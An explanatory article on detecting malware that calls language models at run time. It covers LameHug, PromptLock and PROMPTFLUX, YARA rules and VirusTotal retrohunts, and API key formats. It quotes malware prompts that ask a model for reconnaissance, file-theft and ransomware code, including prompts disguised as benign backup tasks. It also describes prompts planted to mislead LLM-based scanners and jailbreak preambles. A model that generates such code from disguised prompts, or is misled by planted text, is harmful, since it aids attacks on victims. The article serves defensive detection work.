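# Finding malware that uses language models by its embedded API keys and prompts

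## Malware that calls a language model, and what it has to carry

LLM-enabled malware is malicious software that calls a large language model (LLM) while it runs. An ordinary malicious program contains the instructions its author wrote, or downloads them from a server the author controls. An LLM-enabled program sends a model a prompt, usually in plain English, that describes what it needs, and executes the commands or code the model returns. It therefore needs a way to reach a model and a prompt to send. Many of the known samples (a sample is one distinct file, identified by its cryptographic hash) hold both as text, so an analyst can search a large archive of files for them without running any of the files.

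### How a program calls a model

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Hugging Face let other people's software use the models on their servers through an application programming interface (API). The program sends a web request to a fixed address, called the endpoint. The request contains the name of a model, a prompt and an API key. The prompt is the natural-language text that the model responds to. Programmers often put the part that stays the same between requests, which sets the model's role and rules, in a separate system prompt. The API key is a secret string that identifies the customer to the provider, including for billing. The provider's server runs the model on the prompt and returns the resulting text, which the program then uses as its author programmed it to.

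An experimental piece of malware called PROMPTFLUX contains all the parts needed to call a language model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes it as a script with an API key written into its code. The script uses the key to send a request to the endpoint for Google's Gemini models, specifying the model "gemini-1.5-flash-latest". The prompt requests code in VBScript, a Windows scripting language, that would help the program evade antivirus software, and tells the model to output only the code. That last instruction is common in malware prompts because a program will read the reply, and an introductory sentence would keep it from running as code.

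Analysts can study such a file through static analysis, which means reading its text strings, code and embedded data without running it, or through dynamic analysis, which means running it on an isolated machine and recording what it does. With conventional malware, both methods often lead to the same malicious code. With LLM-enabled malware, static analysis yields only the request to the model, and analysts must run the malware live to get the model's answer. However, static analysis still works on a sample whose key has stopped working, which would do very little on a test machine. It also takes little enough computing to apply to a whole archive.

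### Which malware counts

People use "AI malware" for several quite different things. SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, an account of a hunt for LLM-enabled malware by the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, separates five ways in which attackers use language models:

1. As a lure. Attackers distribute fake or backdoored "AI assistants" because people want to install AI software.
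2. As a target. A company builds a model into its own systems, and an attacker feeds that model text which it then treats as instructions (prompt injection).
3. As a programmer. A model writes some or all of the malware's code.
4. As an assistant to the operator, who uses a chatbot to draft phishing emails or sort stolen data. Products sold under names like WormGPT belong here; SentinelLABS found that they are often ChatGPT with a preamble meant to get around its safety rules.
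5. As a component. The malware itself calls a model.

Only malware that calls a model itself is LLM-enabled malware, and only this kind has to leave traces of model use in the malicious file. When a model has merely written the code, the file needs no key or prompt because the model was used only before the file existed. When the operator chats with a model, the traces stay on the operator's computer and with the provider.

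The categories overlap in practice, and a prompt inside a malicious file isn't enough to show which one the file belongs to. FRUITSHELL, a remote-control program that Google Threat Intelligence Group saw in real operations, contains prompts meant to mislead security products that use a language model to inspect files.

Other research groups use much broader definitions. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, counts a sample as "AI-enabled" if AI plays a part in its function, its delivery or just its branding, which includes cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. Of the 405 samples collected, 12 had appeared on customers' machines. These came from five families (a family is a group of samples that share code and that analysts treat as one program), including FunkSec, ransomware probably written with a model's help,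 and a trojan posing as a recipe app. Unit 42's descriptions of the five mention no call to a model at run time. The report's conclusion that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes" is therefore a fair summary of those 12 files, but it doesn't apply to LLM-enabled malware, which is defined by a change in how the code executes.

Cisco's research group, Talos, uses the term "AI-integrated malware", which *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026), a description of the group's search toolkit, defines as malware that uses, targets or exploits AI systems, including by stealing credentials. This definition would cover a program that steals API keys but never calls a model, which the narrower definition would exclude. The security company Arctic Wolf reported that more than 22,000 distinct files triggered its "AI-focused" detection rules between February 2025 and February 2026, but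 those rules also matched AI-written code. Neither 405 nor 22,000 is a count of malware that calls a model, and the difference between them mostly reflects different definitions.

### LameHug

The best-documented example from a real attack is LameHug. On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned of emails, supposedly from a ministry official, circulating among government bodies. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), the sender used a compromised email account and attached a ZIP archive named to look like a PDF. The archive contained a Windows executable that its author had made from a Python script with PyInstaller, a common tool for packaging scripts to run on machines without Python.

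CERT-UA linked the activity, with moderate confidence, to the hacking group APT28. Russian special services control the group, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a summary by SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency to which CERT-UA belongs. Google tracks the same malware as PROMPTSTEAL, and MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tools and techniques, lists the two names as one program in its entry *LAMEHUG* (2026). It was the first malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen querying a language model in live operations.

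LameHug shows the victim something harmless. One variant opens a decoy PDF. Others pose as an "uncensored" AI image generator, so LameHug is also an example of AI as a lure. *From Prompt to Payload*, a technical analysis by the security software company Splunk, found that the image generator does produce pictures, through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts openly available models. Meanwhile, a second thread of the program starts a function named LLM_QUERY_EX, which carries out the attack.

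That function sends prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, again through Hugging Face. SentinelLABS found that the prompts tell the model to act as a Windows system administrator. *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (Simonovich, 2025) gives the text of the two requests. The first is for commands, all on one line, to create a folder, gather information on the computer's hardware, processes, services, network and Windows domain, and write each result to a text file. It ends with "Return only commands, without markdown." The second is for commands to copy Office documents, PDFs and text files from the user's Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders into the same folder.

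The model returns a single long command line. The one CERT-UA recorded, which Simonovich reproduces, creates the folder and then chains together about twenty standard Windows commands, including `systeminfo` for the general configuration, `tasklist` for running programs, `ipconfig /all` for the network, and a string of `dsquery` commands for the users and computers in the domain. Static analysis of the file can't find these commands because the file doesn't contain them. Splunk recovered them through dynamic analysis, by intercepting the model's replies.

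LameHug executes the line the model returns without checking it, or "blindly", as Google Threat Intelligence Group put it. It then uploads the results and the copied documents to the attackers. One version uses an encrypted file-transfer connection, and another uses a web request to a compromised site.

The file also has to carry credentials for Hugging Face. SentinelLABS counted 284 different Hugging Face API keys across the samples it examined. Simonovich put the number at about 270, but listed four samples where SentinelLABS listed 17, which may explain the difference. The keys had appeared in a dump of leaked credentials in 2023, so the attackers were very likely using other people's accounts. SentinelLABS says the extra keys provide redundancy, since a program with only one key would stop working if the provider revoked it.

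I doubt the attackers gained much from this design. eSecurity Planet's *APT28's Toolkit* quotes Süleyman Özarslan of Picus Security, who called LameHug "arguably the most inefficient malware design" he had seen in years because it relies on an outside service for basic reconnaissance commands. That seems right to me, but the design has one benefit, which is that defenders can't detect the file by looking for commands it doesn't contain.

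*(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "The criticism is fair, although commands that are absent from the file can't give the file away.")*

Even that benefit is limited, because the commands become visible once they run. Splunk published detection rules for several of them. Simonovich took the simple code and the undisguised use of a public AI service as signs that APT28 was testing an idea.

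### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET found a more ambitious program on VirusTotal, a Google-owned service where people upload suspicious files for scanning. ESET (2025) named it PromptLock and called it the first known AI-powered ransomware, but said it had not seen the program used in an attack. PromptLock turned out to be a prototype from New York University. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ransomware 3.0* that they built it to find out whether a model could run a ransomware attack from start to finish without a human operator.

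LameHug obtains two command lines from its model, while PromptLock obtains whole programs in the scripting language Lua. PromptLock's file contains a Lua interpreter, so it can run the model's code directly from memory on Windows or Linux. The file also contains a series of prompts for the stages of an attack: survey the machine, pick out sensitive files, then steal, encrypt or destroy them, and write a ransom note. After each piece of generated code runs, PromptLock prompts the model to check the log for whether it worked. If it didn't, PromptLock uses the model's feedback in another attempt.

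The prompts avoid mentioning ransomware. One that SentinelLABS extracted begins, "We need to back up several files to a remote server." Others contain many warnings about technical details, such as which mode to use when opening a file, presumably because the model kept getting them wrong.

PromptLock also differs in using OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models through Ollama, free software for running models on one's own hardware. Even the smaller model takes up about 14 gigabytes, too much to include in the malware, and in the experiments the model ran on a separate machine on the local network. Raz and colleagues chose open models partly because commercial providers block such requests and may revoke the key or suspend the account. An attacker who runs the server needs no commercial key, but the program still needs the server's address and the prompts.

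### The argument from access and prompts

LameHug and PromptLock were among the cases from which SentinelLABS worked out its search method. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Antivirus signatures match fixed content, such as a stretch of malicious code. If a model writes that code during each run, the code isn't in the file and may differ every time, so no signature for it will work reliably.
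2. The program still can't obtain the code without access to a model and a prompt that describes what to produce.
3. The program must therefore contain its prompts and its means of access.
4. Most developers use a handful of commercial services and standard software libraries, so keys, endpoints and message formats have recognizable shapes. Analysts can search for those shapes in files they know nothing else about.

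The first step has good experimental support. Raz and colleagues ran their prototype across 30 sets of test files, on a simulated personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, and no two pieces of generated code were identical, even when the prompts were. This variation depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each successive word fragment. The experiments used a temperature of 1.0, and a lower one would have produced more repetition.

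Signatures are still useful here because the parts of the program that the model doesn't write stay fixed. Li and Moutos compared two versions of LameHug in *What Is LameHug?* and found the LLM_QUERY_EX function in both. A signature could match code like that once somebody has found the first sample. Finding the first sample of a family nobody has described is harder, because an analyst needs something that unrelated families have in common. Their need for prompts and access to a model is a good candidate.

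The third step, which infers what a program's file contains from what the program needs while running, is the weak one. A program could fetch its prompts from a server after it starts. It could also use a key or a model it finds on the victim's machine, as Raz and colleagues suggest future malware might. Even when the text is in the file, a simple search may miss it. Li and Moutos found LameHug's prompts in plain text in the older version and in Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into letters and digits, in the newer one. Anybody can decode Base64, but a search for the prompts' English words won't find them in that form.

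SentinelLABS writes that the malware "must include" API keys and prompts, and Fetterman writes that attackers "inevitably" leave such markers, but "usually" would be safer. SentinelLABS does call its claim a working assumption when it describes its own hunt, and that assumption led it to MalTerminal, a previously unreported program that requests ransomware code from GPT-4. But a search for embedded keys and prompts can only return files that contain them, so it can't show how much LLM-enabled malware carries neither. Evidence on that has to come from samples that analysts found some other way.

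## How YARA rules and retrohunts search a malware archive

Analysts usually search large collections of files with YARA, a free pattern-matching tool. The analyst writes a YARA rule, which lists patterns and the condition a file must meet to match, and YARA reports every file that matches. YARA's main author, Victor Alvarez of VirusTotal, has rewritten the tool as YARA-X. According to VirusTotal's *YARA-X 1.0.0* (2025), about 99% of existing rules work in YARA-X without changes, and the original YARA now gets only bug fixes.

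### The parts of a rule

Every rule has a name and a condition, and nearly every rule has patterns. VirusTotal's *Anatomy of a rule* describes three types of pattern:

- A text string, such as `"text here"`, matches exactly those characters, including capitals. Adding the word `nocase` makes YARA ignore capitals, and `wide` makes it look for text that takes up two bytes per character, as text in Windows programs often does. Other modifiers look for the string in simple encodings.
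- A hexadecimal string, such as `{ E2 34 ?? C8 }`, matches raw bytes. The question marks stand for any byte, and a number range in square brackets stands for a gap of that length. This type suits machine code better than keys and prompts, which are text.
- A regular expression describes the shape of a text. For example, `/md5: [0-9a-fA-F]{32}/` matches "md5: " followed by 32 hexadecimal digits, whatever they are. API keys need this type, because each key is different but a provider's keys share a format.

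The condition combines the patterns with "and", "or" and "not". It can also require any three patterns from a list, or set limits on the file's size. An example in YARA's manual requires one string to appear exactly six times and another more than ten times.

### How the engine finds a match

Testing a regular expression at every position in every file would take far too long. YARA first looks for atoms, which are short fixed fragments that any match must contain. Regéciová, in *Know your YARA rules series*, divides the process into four steps:

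1. YARA picks one or more atoms of up to four bytes from each pattern.
2. It combines the atoms from all the rules into a single search structure, an Aho-Corasick automaton, and reads through the file once, noting every place where an atom occurs.
3. At each of those places, it tests the full pattern.
4. It works out whether each rule's condition is true.

The source code of YARA-X illustrates the first step with the expression `/abc.*ed[0-9]+fgh/`. A file without "abc" can't match, so YARA never has to test the full expression on it. The expression `/(abc|efg)/` can match either fragment, so YARA has to look for both. When YARA can choose between atoms, it favors long ones with varied bytes, because they turn up by chance less often.

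The automaton can look for many atoms in one pass because it keeps track of partial matches. Regéciová's example is a search for "she" and "his" in the word "shisa". After "sh", an "e" would complete "she", but the next letter is "i". The automaton doesn't have to start again, because the "h" it has just read could also begin "his", which it finds two letters later. Alvarez (2026) writes in *YARA-X just got faster* that YARA-X searches for hundreds of thousands of byte strings at once this way. In his benchmark, it ran a large public rule collection over 500 random VirusTotal files, totaling about 24 gigabytes, in 26 seconds.

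A pattern without a good atom loses this advantage. *SlowPattern*, the docs.rs page on YARA-X's warning about such patterns, gives the example `{00 [1-10] 01}`, which means a zero byte, a gap of one to ten bytes, and a byte with the value one. Most programs are full of zero bytes, so YARA would test the full pattern almost constantly. Regeciova (2022) ran the old engine with a rule that included `/\w.*\d/`, which matches a letter, digit or underscore followed by a digit anywhere later on the line. Scanning 5.9 gigabytes took almost 45 minutes.

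One slow pattern delays every other rule in the same scan. VirusTotal therefore refuses rules that produce performance warnings, and it interrupts a rule that takes more than 90 seconds on a file. Alvarez (2024) notes that an interrupted scan can miss matches for whoever wrote the slow rule and for other users. These timeouts affected about 2% of scanned files before VirusTotal moved to YARA-X, and under 0.2% afterwards. Restricting a rule to small files didn't solve the problem in the old engine, because it checked the rule's condition, including the file size, only after searching for the patterns.

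A fixed prefix is therefore very useful when searching for API keys. A key made entirely of random letters and digits provides no rare fragment to look for, and long runs of such characters are common in files for other reasons. Alvarez (2025) tested an expression for 64 to 512 Base64 characters followed by a zero byte on a file with a very large block of Base64 text near the end. The old engine looked only for the zero byte and made 7,024 full tests. YARA-X looked for longer fragments, which is usually the better strategy, but this file was full of them, so it made about a hundred times as many tests.

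### A rule for keys and chat messages

Many model providers expect a request to contain a list of messages, each labeled with a role such as "system" or "user". A rule can look for that structure and a key in the same file:

```
rule key_and_chat_message
{
    strings:
        $key  = /sk-ant-api03-[A-Za-z0-9_-]{20,120}/
        $role = /["']role["']\s{0,5}:\s{0,5}["'](system|user)["']/
    condition:
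        $key and $role
}
```

The first pattern is the prefix of an Anthropic key followed by 20 to 120 more characters. Red Hot Cyber's *First malware with integrated GPT-4 discovered* gives this prefix as an example of the ones SentinelLABS searched for. The second pattern is the word "role" in quotation marks, a colon, and one of two values, with some spaces allowed. Suppose YARA picks `api0` as the atom for the first pattern and `role` for the second, and scans three invented files.

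The first file is a harmless note-taking app. Its developer left a key in the program, but the app downloads its message templates from the company's server. YARA finds `api0`, tests the full key pattern there, and the test succeeds. It also finds `role` in the user account setting `"role": "admin"`, but the full test fails because "admin" isn't one of the two values. The file doesn't match because it contains only one of the two patterns.

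The second is a short Python script that contains a key and a list of messages. Both full tests succeed, and YARA reports the file.

The third file is a plain-text record of parole hearings. It contains neither pattern, but YARA finds `role` inside every "parole" and runs the full test each time. The test fails at once because no quotation mark comes before the "r". YARA never finds `api0`, and the file doesn't match.

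The match on the second file shows only that it contains a key-shaped string and a chat message. The script could be malware or a student's homework. The note-taking app would have matched too if its developer had put the templates in the program. The rule would miss LameHug, whose keys are for Hugging Face, and PromptLock, which has no commercial key. Delamotte's *LLM Malware In the Wild* describes a rule that covered OpenAI as well as Anthropic credentials. SentinelLABS ran it on files from VirusTotal.

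### Who uploads to VirusTotal

Anyone can send VirusTotal a file, through its website or from a program. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service checks each file with more than 70 antivirus scanners and other tools, then shares the results with the uploader and the companies that make the scanners. VirusTotal began by giving users free reports and passing their files to antivirus companies as new samples. Paying customers can also search the uploaded files and download them for study.

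Some people upload suspicious attachments they have received. Software developers upload their programs to check whether a scanner wrongly flags them, an example given in VirusTotal's *Build your profile & retrieve your API key*. Security companies upload samples to share them with one another. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) explains that malware developers often upload a program to check whether scanners detect it, then revise it until none do.

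The archive therefore holds a lot of harmless software. Van Liebergen and colleagues collected VirusTotal reports on 235 million files from December 2020 to December 2021. In the last month, when they recorded every report, about a million new files arrived each day, and no scanner flagged 53% of them on first upload. A search for embedded keys covers all these files, including any ordinary app whose developer forgot to remove a key. But a YARA rule doesn't depend on the scanners' verdicts, so it can find malware that every scanner has missed.

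### Live hunts and retrohunts

VirusTotal's customers can run YARA rules in two ways. A live hunt checks each file against a rule when somebody submits the file and whenever the service re-analyzes it, and notifies the rule's owner of any match, according to Google Threat Intelligence's *Livehunt*. A retrohunt runs a new rule over files that VirusTotal has already collected. An analyst who has just learned of a new kind of malware can use a retrohunt to look for earlier versions that nobody recognized at the time.

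A retrohunt scans more than 500 million files, about 680 terabytes, in two to three hours. VirusTotal's *Retrohunt* sets these limits:

- It covers files that users sent in the past 12 months, or the past 3 months for customers without the Hunting Pro service.
- It skips files larger than 100 megabytes.
- It returns at most 10,000 matches per job.
- A job can contain up to 300 rules, with a total of one megabyte of text.

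In a collection of 500 million files, a rule reaches the limit of 10,000 matches if it matches one file in 50,000, and a rule for a popular provider's keys could easily do that. Analysts can get an early warning by running the rule on a separate set of about a million files that VirusTotal knows to be harmless, which usually takes less than a minute. Twenty matches in that set would be the same rate of one in 50,000.

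Because of the time limit, a retrohunt can miss older LLM-enabled malware. One that starts in December 2026 would not scan a LameHug file last uploaded in July 2025. The size limit would exclude most programs that contain their own language model, even a fairly small one.

Analysts often use both kinds of hunt on the same malware. In a case that VirusTotal (2025) published, the security company Acronis searched for documents from SideWinder, a hacking group that targets governments in South Asia. Acronis began with a deliberately broad live hunt for new Office documents that exploited either of two old vulnerabilities and came from one of seven countries. It advises setting a daily limit on notifications at this stage. After studying the matches, it wrote a narrower rule around two byte sequences from the group's documents. A retrohunt using the same logic showed that SideWinder had been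 using the same methods for months, changing only the topics of its decoy documents.

Acronis gave up some coverage to get fewer false alarms, a tradeoff analysts describe in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a rule's matches that are files the analyst was looking for. Recall is the share of all such files that the rule matches. Analysts can estimate precision by examining the matches, or a random sample of them. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on files the rule didn't find. Even a rule with perfect recall on VirusTotal would miss malware that nobody has uploaded there.

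### Malware that isn't in the archive

VirusTotal probably lacks a lot of malware. Van Liebergen and colleagues compared a year of VirusTotal reports with records from tens of millions of Windows devices that ran a large security company's antivirus software. Only 1.2% to 1.8% of the malicious files on VirusTotal, depending on how many scanners had to flag a file, also appeared on those devices. The company had also detected 11.9 million malicious files that didn't appear in that year's VirusTotal reports. The researchers looked up a random million of them, and 89% had never been on VirusTotal.

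The ten most common malware families on VirusTotal also didn't overlap with the ten most common on the devices. Viruses and worms, which produce huge numbers of slightly different copies, dominated the archive, while unwanted programs such as adware dominated the devices. A family with a thousand variants counts as a thousand samples even if it has infected almost nobody. These figures are from 2021 and cover only Windows devices belonging to one company's customers, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to LLM-enabled malware. But the reasons for the mismatch remain, so the number of matching samples on VirusTotal is a poor guide to how many people a family has attacked.

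Organizations can deliberately keep files they can't share out of VirusTotal's archive by using *Private Scanning*, which deletes the files after about 24 hours by default. A victim of a targeted attack has good reason to do this if the malicious file contains confidential information. Researchers and malware developers also upload prototypes, which adds programs that have never been used in an attack, such as PromptLock.

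Other datasets can have the same gaps. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* describes VirusTotal as the security community's de facto center for sharing malware, and researchers also rely on it for labels. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of Mac malware, took samples from VirusShare, a separate archive, but dropped those that VirusTotal didn't have because that left them without labels.

YARA reads a file's bytes as they are stored, so it can also miss a prompt that is compressed or encrypted, even if the archive contains the file. VirusTotal partly compensates for this in live hunts, which unpack Windows programs that use certain packers and scan both the packed and unpacked versions. Packers are tools that compress a program and restore it at launch.

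### The state of public rules

Many analysts start from rules that others have published, which vary in quality. In *Mining the YARA Ecosystem*, Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen (2026) collected 8.4 million rules from 1,853 GitHub repositories, but found only about 94,400 distinct rules after grouping near-identical ones. Ten authors accounted for 80% of the copying of rules between repositories.

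Few people maintain copied YARA rules. When authors correct a rule, the copies in other repositories stay unchanged. The median repository had gone 782 days without an update, and a median of about 4.2 years passed between a rule's first appearance and its arrival in another repository.

Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues tested the 14,595 rules that appeared in at least three repositories. An automatic check of how the rules were written gave them an average score of 99.4 out of 100, but on real files many matched nothing or matched harmless software. One rule for Base64 text produced 1,337 false positives and was among the slowest, because its pattern has no fixed fragment. Another rule, which looked for specific machine code in a specific part of a program, was fast and produced no false positives.

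The study also reports low recall, but this is weaker evidence of a problem, because many YARA rules target a single family and so miss most files in a mixed collection of malware. The paper gives the size of its test set as 6,026 files in one place and 1,910 in another, so its general pattern is safer to rely on than its exact error rates.

How quickly a public rule appears depends heavily on publicity. Among 14 families that the researchers selected, the WannaCry ransomware had a rule on the day of its disclosure, while the first rule for QakBot, a banking trojan that attackers later used to install other malware, took more than 12 years to appear. LLM-enabled malware gets plenty of publicity, so rules for it may appear quickly. Keeping them current is harder, because if a provider changes its key format, every old copy of a rule will still search for the old format.

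## Matching API keys

Programmers often publish their API keys by accident, in shared source code or on web pages. Many providers put a fixed marker in every key so that automatic scanners can find leaked keys before strangers use them at the owner's expense. Anthropic gave the search pattern for its keys to GitLab, a platform where programmers store code, according to GitLab's *Add detection rule for Anthropic API keys*. A YARA rule can use the same markers to find malware that contains API keys.

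### The markers in Anthropic and OpenAI keys

SentinelLABS describes two of these markers in its account of the 2025 VirusTotal search. Anthropic's keys began with `sk-ant-api03`, and OpenAI's contained the characters `T3BlbkFJ`.

An Anthropic key is 108 characters long. It consists of the prefix, a hyphen, 86 characters, another hyphen, and 8 more characters, where the 86 and the 8 can be letters, digits, hyphens or underscores. The pattern that Anthropic gave GitLab accepts any three lowercase letters and two digits in place of `api03`, so it would still work if Anthropic moved on to `api04`.

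OpenAI's marker is the company's name in Base64, which represents data with 64 characters. Base64 splits every three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits. Each group has a value from 0 to 63, which stands for one character: 0 to 25 for the capital letters, 26 to 51 for the lowercase letters, 52 to 61 for the digits, and 62 and 63 for + and /. "OpenAI" is six bytes long, so it becomes eight characters.

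| Letters | Three bytes | Four groups of six bits | Values | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ope | 01001111 01110000 01100101 | 010011 110111 000001 100101 | 19, 55, 1, 37 | `T3Bl` |
| nAI | 01101110 01000001 01001001 | 011011 100100 000101 001001 | 27, 36, 5, 9 | `bkFJ` |

These eight characters rarely appear by chance. The probability of a match at any given position in random Base64 is one in 64^8, or about one in 281 trillion. A VirusTotal retrohunt covers about 680 terabytes, and even if all of that were random Base64, the expected number of matches would be only two or three.

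Text that mentions OpenAI is a more likely source of false matches. Programs often store web pages or settings in Base64. If the stored text contains the word "OpenAI", the encoded copy contains `T3BlbkFJ` about a third of the time, when the word starts at the beginning of a three-byte group. A good rule therefore looks for more than the marker. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked secrets, looks for `sk-`, 20 letters or digits, the marker, and 20 more letters or digits, according to its page *OpenAI API Key*. Standard Base64 has no hyphen, so this longer pattern can't match inside encoded text.

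A file that matches the longer pattern almost certainly contains a string in OpenAI's key format, but the key may no longer work and the file may be harmless.

Rules for source code can also fail on compiled programs. The pattern in GitLab's rule requires a word boundary before `sk-ant-`, which means that the preceding character can't be a letter, a digit or an underscore. In GitLab's tests the pattern found the key in 51 of 52 sample texts, and the one it missed had an underscore in front. Such cases are rare in source code, where a key usually stands between quotation marks. But the Go compiler, which produced PromptLock, stores text strings end to end, so the character before a key may be the last letter of an unrelated string. A YARA rule for malware can leave the boundary out:

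```
rule anthropic_or_openai_key
{
    strings:
        $anthropic = /sk-ant-[a-z]{3}[0-9]{2}-[A-Za-z0-9_-]{95}/
        $openai = /sk-[A-Za-z0-9_-]{20,100}T3BlbkFJ[A-Za-z0-9_-]{20,100}/
    condition:
        any of them
}
```

The Anthropic pattern ends by matching 95 characters, made up of 86 characters, a hyphen and 8 more. The OpenAI pattern allows a range of lengths because OpenAI has changed the length of its keys.

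### Which formats still hold in 2026

Providers sometimes change their key formats and may accept several versions at once, according to GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns*. An early rule for OpenAI keys, in GitLab's *Adding open AI Token rule to Secret Detection*, matched `sk-` followed by 48 letters or digits. In April 2024 OpenAI began replacing those keys with project keys, which it made longer that September, according to GitGuardian's *OpenAI Project API Key v2*. The new keys begin with `sk-proj-`, and the early rule misses them because it doesn't allow the hyphen after "proj".

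GitGuardian finds 13 of the longer project keys in every million commits (a commit is one saved change to a code project), but only 0.35 keys in the old format. A rule that matches only the old format would now find less than 3% of the two kinds together.

The marker that SentinelLABS used, `T3BlbkFJ`, has lasted better. The rules in BoostSecurity's *AI Service Detector*, part of a tool that looks for exposed credentials, require it in OpenAI's project, service-account and admin keys as well as in the old ones. They still use `sk-ant-api03-` for ordinary Anthropic keys. None of GitGuardian's six releases in November 2026 announced a new key format for either company.

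SentinelLABS wrote that all current Anthropic keys had the `api03` prefix, but this no longer holds. GitHub lists five kinds of Anthropic credential, including admin, service-account and user keys, though it doesn't publish their formats. BoostSecurity gives the admin prefix as `sk-ant-admin01-`. The pattern that Anthropic gave GitLab also misses this prefix, because it expects three letters where "admin" has five. Missing admin keys probably matters little, since they are for managing an organization's other keys, but missing a service-account key could matter more.

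Other providers' keys are mostly harder to search for:

| Key | Fixed part | Difficulty for a rule | GitGuardian's finds per million commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `sk-ant-api03-` | Misses some other Anthropic credentials | 7.12 |
| OpenAI, longer project keys | `sk-proj-`, then `T3BlbkFJ` further on | Little | 13 |
| OpenAI, old format | `sk-`, then `T3BlbkFJ` after 20 characters | Little | 0.35 |
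| Hugging Face | `hf_` or `api_org_` | `hf_` also begins ordinary variable names | no figure |
| Google, new Gemini keys | `AQ.` | Short marker; misses older malware | no figure |
| Google, standard keys | `AIza` | Other Google services use it too | no figure |
| DeepSeek | `sk-` | OpenAI keys begin the same way | 11 |
| Mistral | none | Needs the word "mistral" in the same text | 0.34 |

LameHug's keys are for Hugging Face, so a rule that finds it by its keys has to search for the prefix `hf_`. Harmless code also contains this prefix, in names such as `hf_token` or `hf_model`, so the rule has to check that a long run of letters or digits follows it.

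Google's standard keys produce far more unwanted matches. For years, Google used the same key format for Maps, Gemini and its app-building platform Firebase. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* reports that the security company Quokka scanned 250,000 mobile apps and found Google keys in 39.5% of them. At that rate, about 25,000 apps would fill a retrohunt's limit of 10,000 matches, and most of the apps would probably have no connection with a language model. The marker `AIza` is also short enough to appear by chance, about 60,000 times in a trillion random Base64 characters.

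An analyst can't tell from a Google API key which service it is for. When somebody enabled Gemini in a Google Cloud project, the project's existing keys could then call Gemini too, and Google gave no warning. Truffle Security, another company that looks for leaked credentials, found 2,863 live keys with this problem on the public internet, according to The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026). So a Gemini key in malware could be one that a shop owner created years ago to put a map on a website.

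Google has since separated the two uses. In the Google forum post *New API keys generated with "AQ." prefix don't work with REST endpoint*, a developer posting as Ali_Shouman reported that every new key began with `AQ.` instead of `AIzaSy` and failed. The developer was told that Google AI Studio, the website where developers get Gemini keys, now creates only the new type. On June 19, 2026, Gemini began refusing unrestricted standard keys, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026). Google planned to refuse the remaining standard keys in September 2026, according to its documentation.

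A search for `AIza` is still useful for older malware. PROMPTFLUX dates from 2025 and presumably contains a standard key, which will have stopped working if Google kept to its schedule. But it would miss new malware with an `AQ.` key, so a rule for Gemini now needs both formats. Analysts who borrow a ready-made rule should also check what it matches. In November 2026, GitGuardian renamed its "Google Gemini API Key" detector to "Google Bard Session Cookie", according to its *Detection Engine Updates Version 2.181* (2026).

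DeepSeek's keys have a prefix, according to GitGuardian's *DeepSeek API Key*, but it isn't distinctive. The examples in Fluid Attacks' *Deepseek Api Key* are `sk-` followed by 32 letters or digits. A search for `T3BlbkFJ` misses these keys, but a search for that pattern finds them. The pattern also matches the first part of some old OpenAI keys unless the rule checks where the key ends. Words such as "task-" and "disk-" contain `sk-` too, though a long unbroken run of letters and digits rarely follows.

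Mistral's keys have no marker. The examples in GitGuardian's *Mistral AI API Key* are 32 letters and digits, a pattern that also matches MD5 hashes, which are file fingerprints that many programs contain in large numbers. GitGuardian looks for such a string only in text that also contains "mistral". The web address of Mistral's service meets that condition, but the detector could miss a key if the program stored the address separately or built it from pieces. GitGuardian doesn't give this detector its "high recall" label, which it reserves for detectors that it expects to miss nothing.

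OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, have a separate type of key, and GitGuardian's *Azure Open AI API key* doesn't have the label either. A rule for OpenAI keys may therefore not recognize the key in a program that uses an OpenAI model through Azure.

These gaps leave out a large share of the keys in circulation. GitGuardian finds more leaked DeepSeek keys than Anthropic keys (the Anthropic count is from its *Claude API Key*). It also finds 5.83 Azure OpenAI keys per million commits. Only about 54% of the keys it finds for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and Azure are in the OpenAI and Anthropic formats that SentinelLABS describes. The comparison is rough, because careless programmers and malware authors may prefer different models, and because GitGuardian probably misses many Mistral keys. Still, an attacker who collects leaked keys will find many that a rule for OpenAI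 and Anthropic doesn't cover.

Ready-made patterns for these other keys also came late. GitHub added default patterns for DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemini keys in the two months before October 2025, according to its *Secret protection expands default pattern support* (2025).

### Grouping samples by their keys

SentinelLABS's search returned several thousand files, too many to read one by one, so SentinelLABS grouped them by the set of keys they contained and began with the files that contained the most. It started with those because LameHug had many spare keys, and an ordinary app usually needs only one.

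Suppose a search returns six files. Files A, B and C each contain only key 1, file D contains only key 2, and files E and F contain the same 40 keys. Grouping the files by key gives the analyst three groups to examine instead of six files. A, B and C are probably versions of one program, so reading one of them may be enough. The analyst would read E and F first, because it's hard to think of an innocent reason for an app to contain 40 keys.

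But some files would rank at the top of the list for innocent reasons, such as a text file of leaked passwords and keys, or a security tool with a large set of test keys. Test values are a known problem in this work. In November 2026, GitGuardian changed more than a dozen of its detectors to ignore credentials that popular software libraries publish in their documentation and tests.

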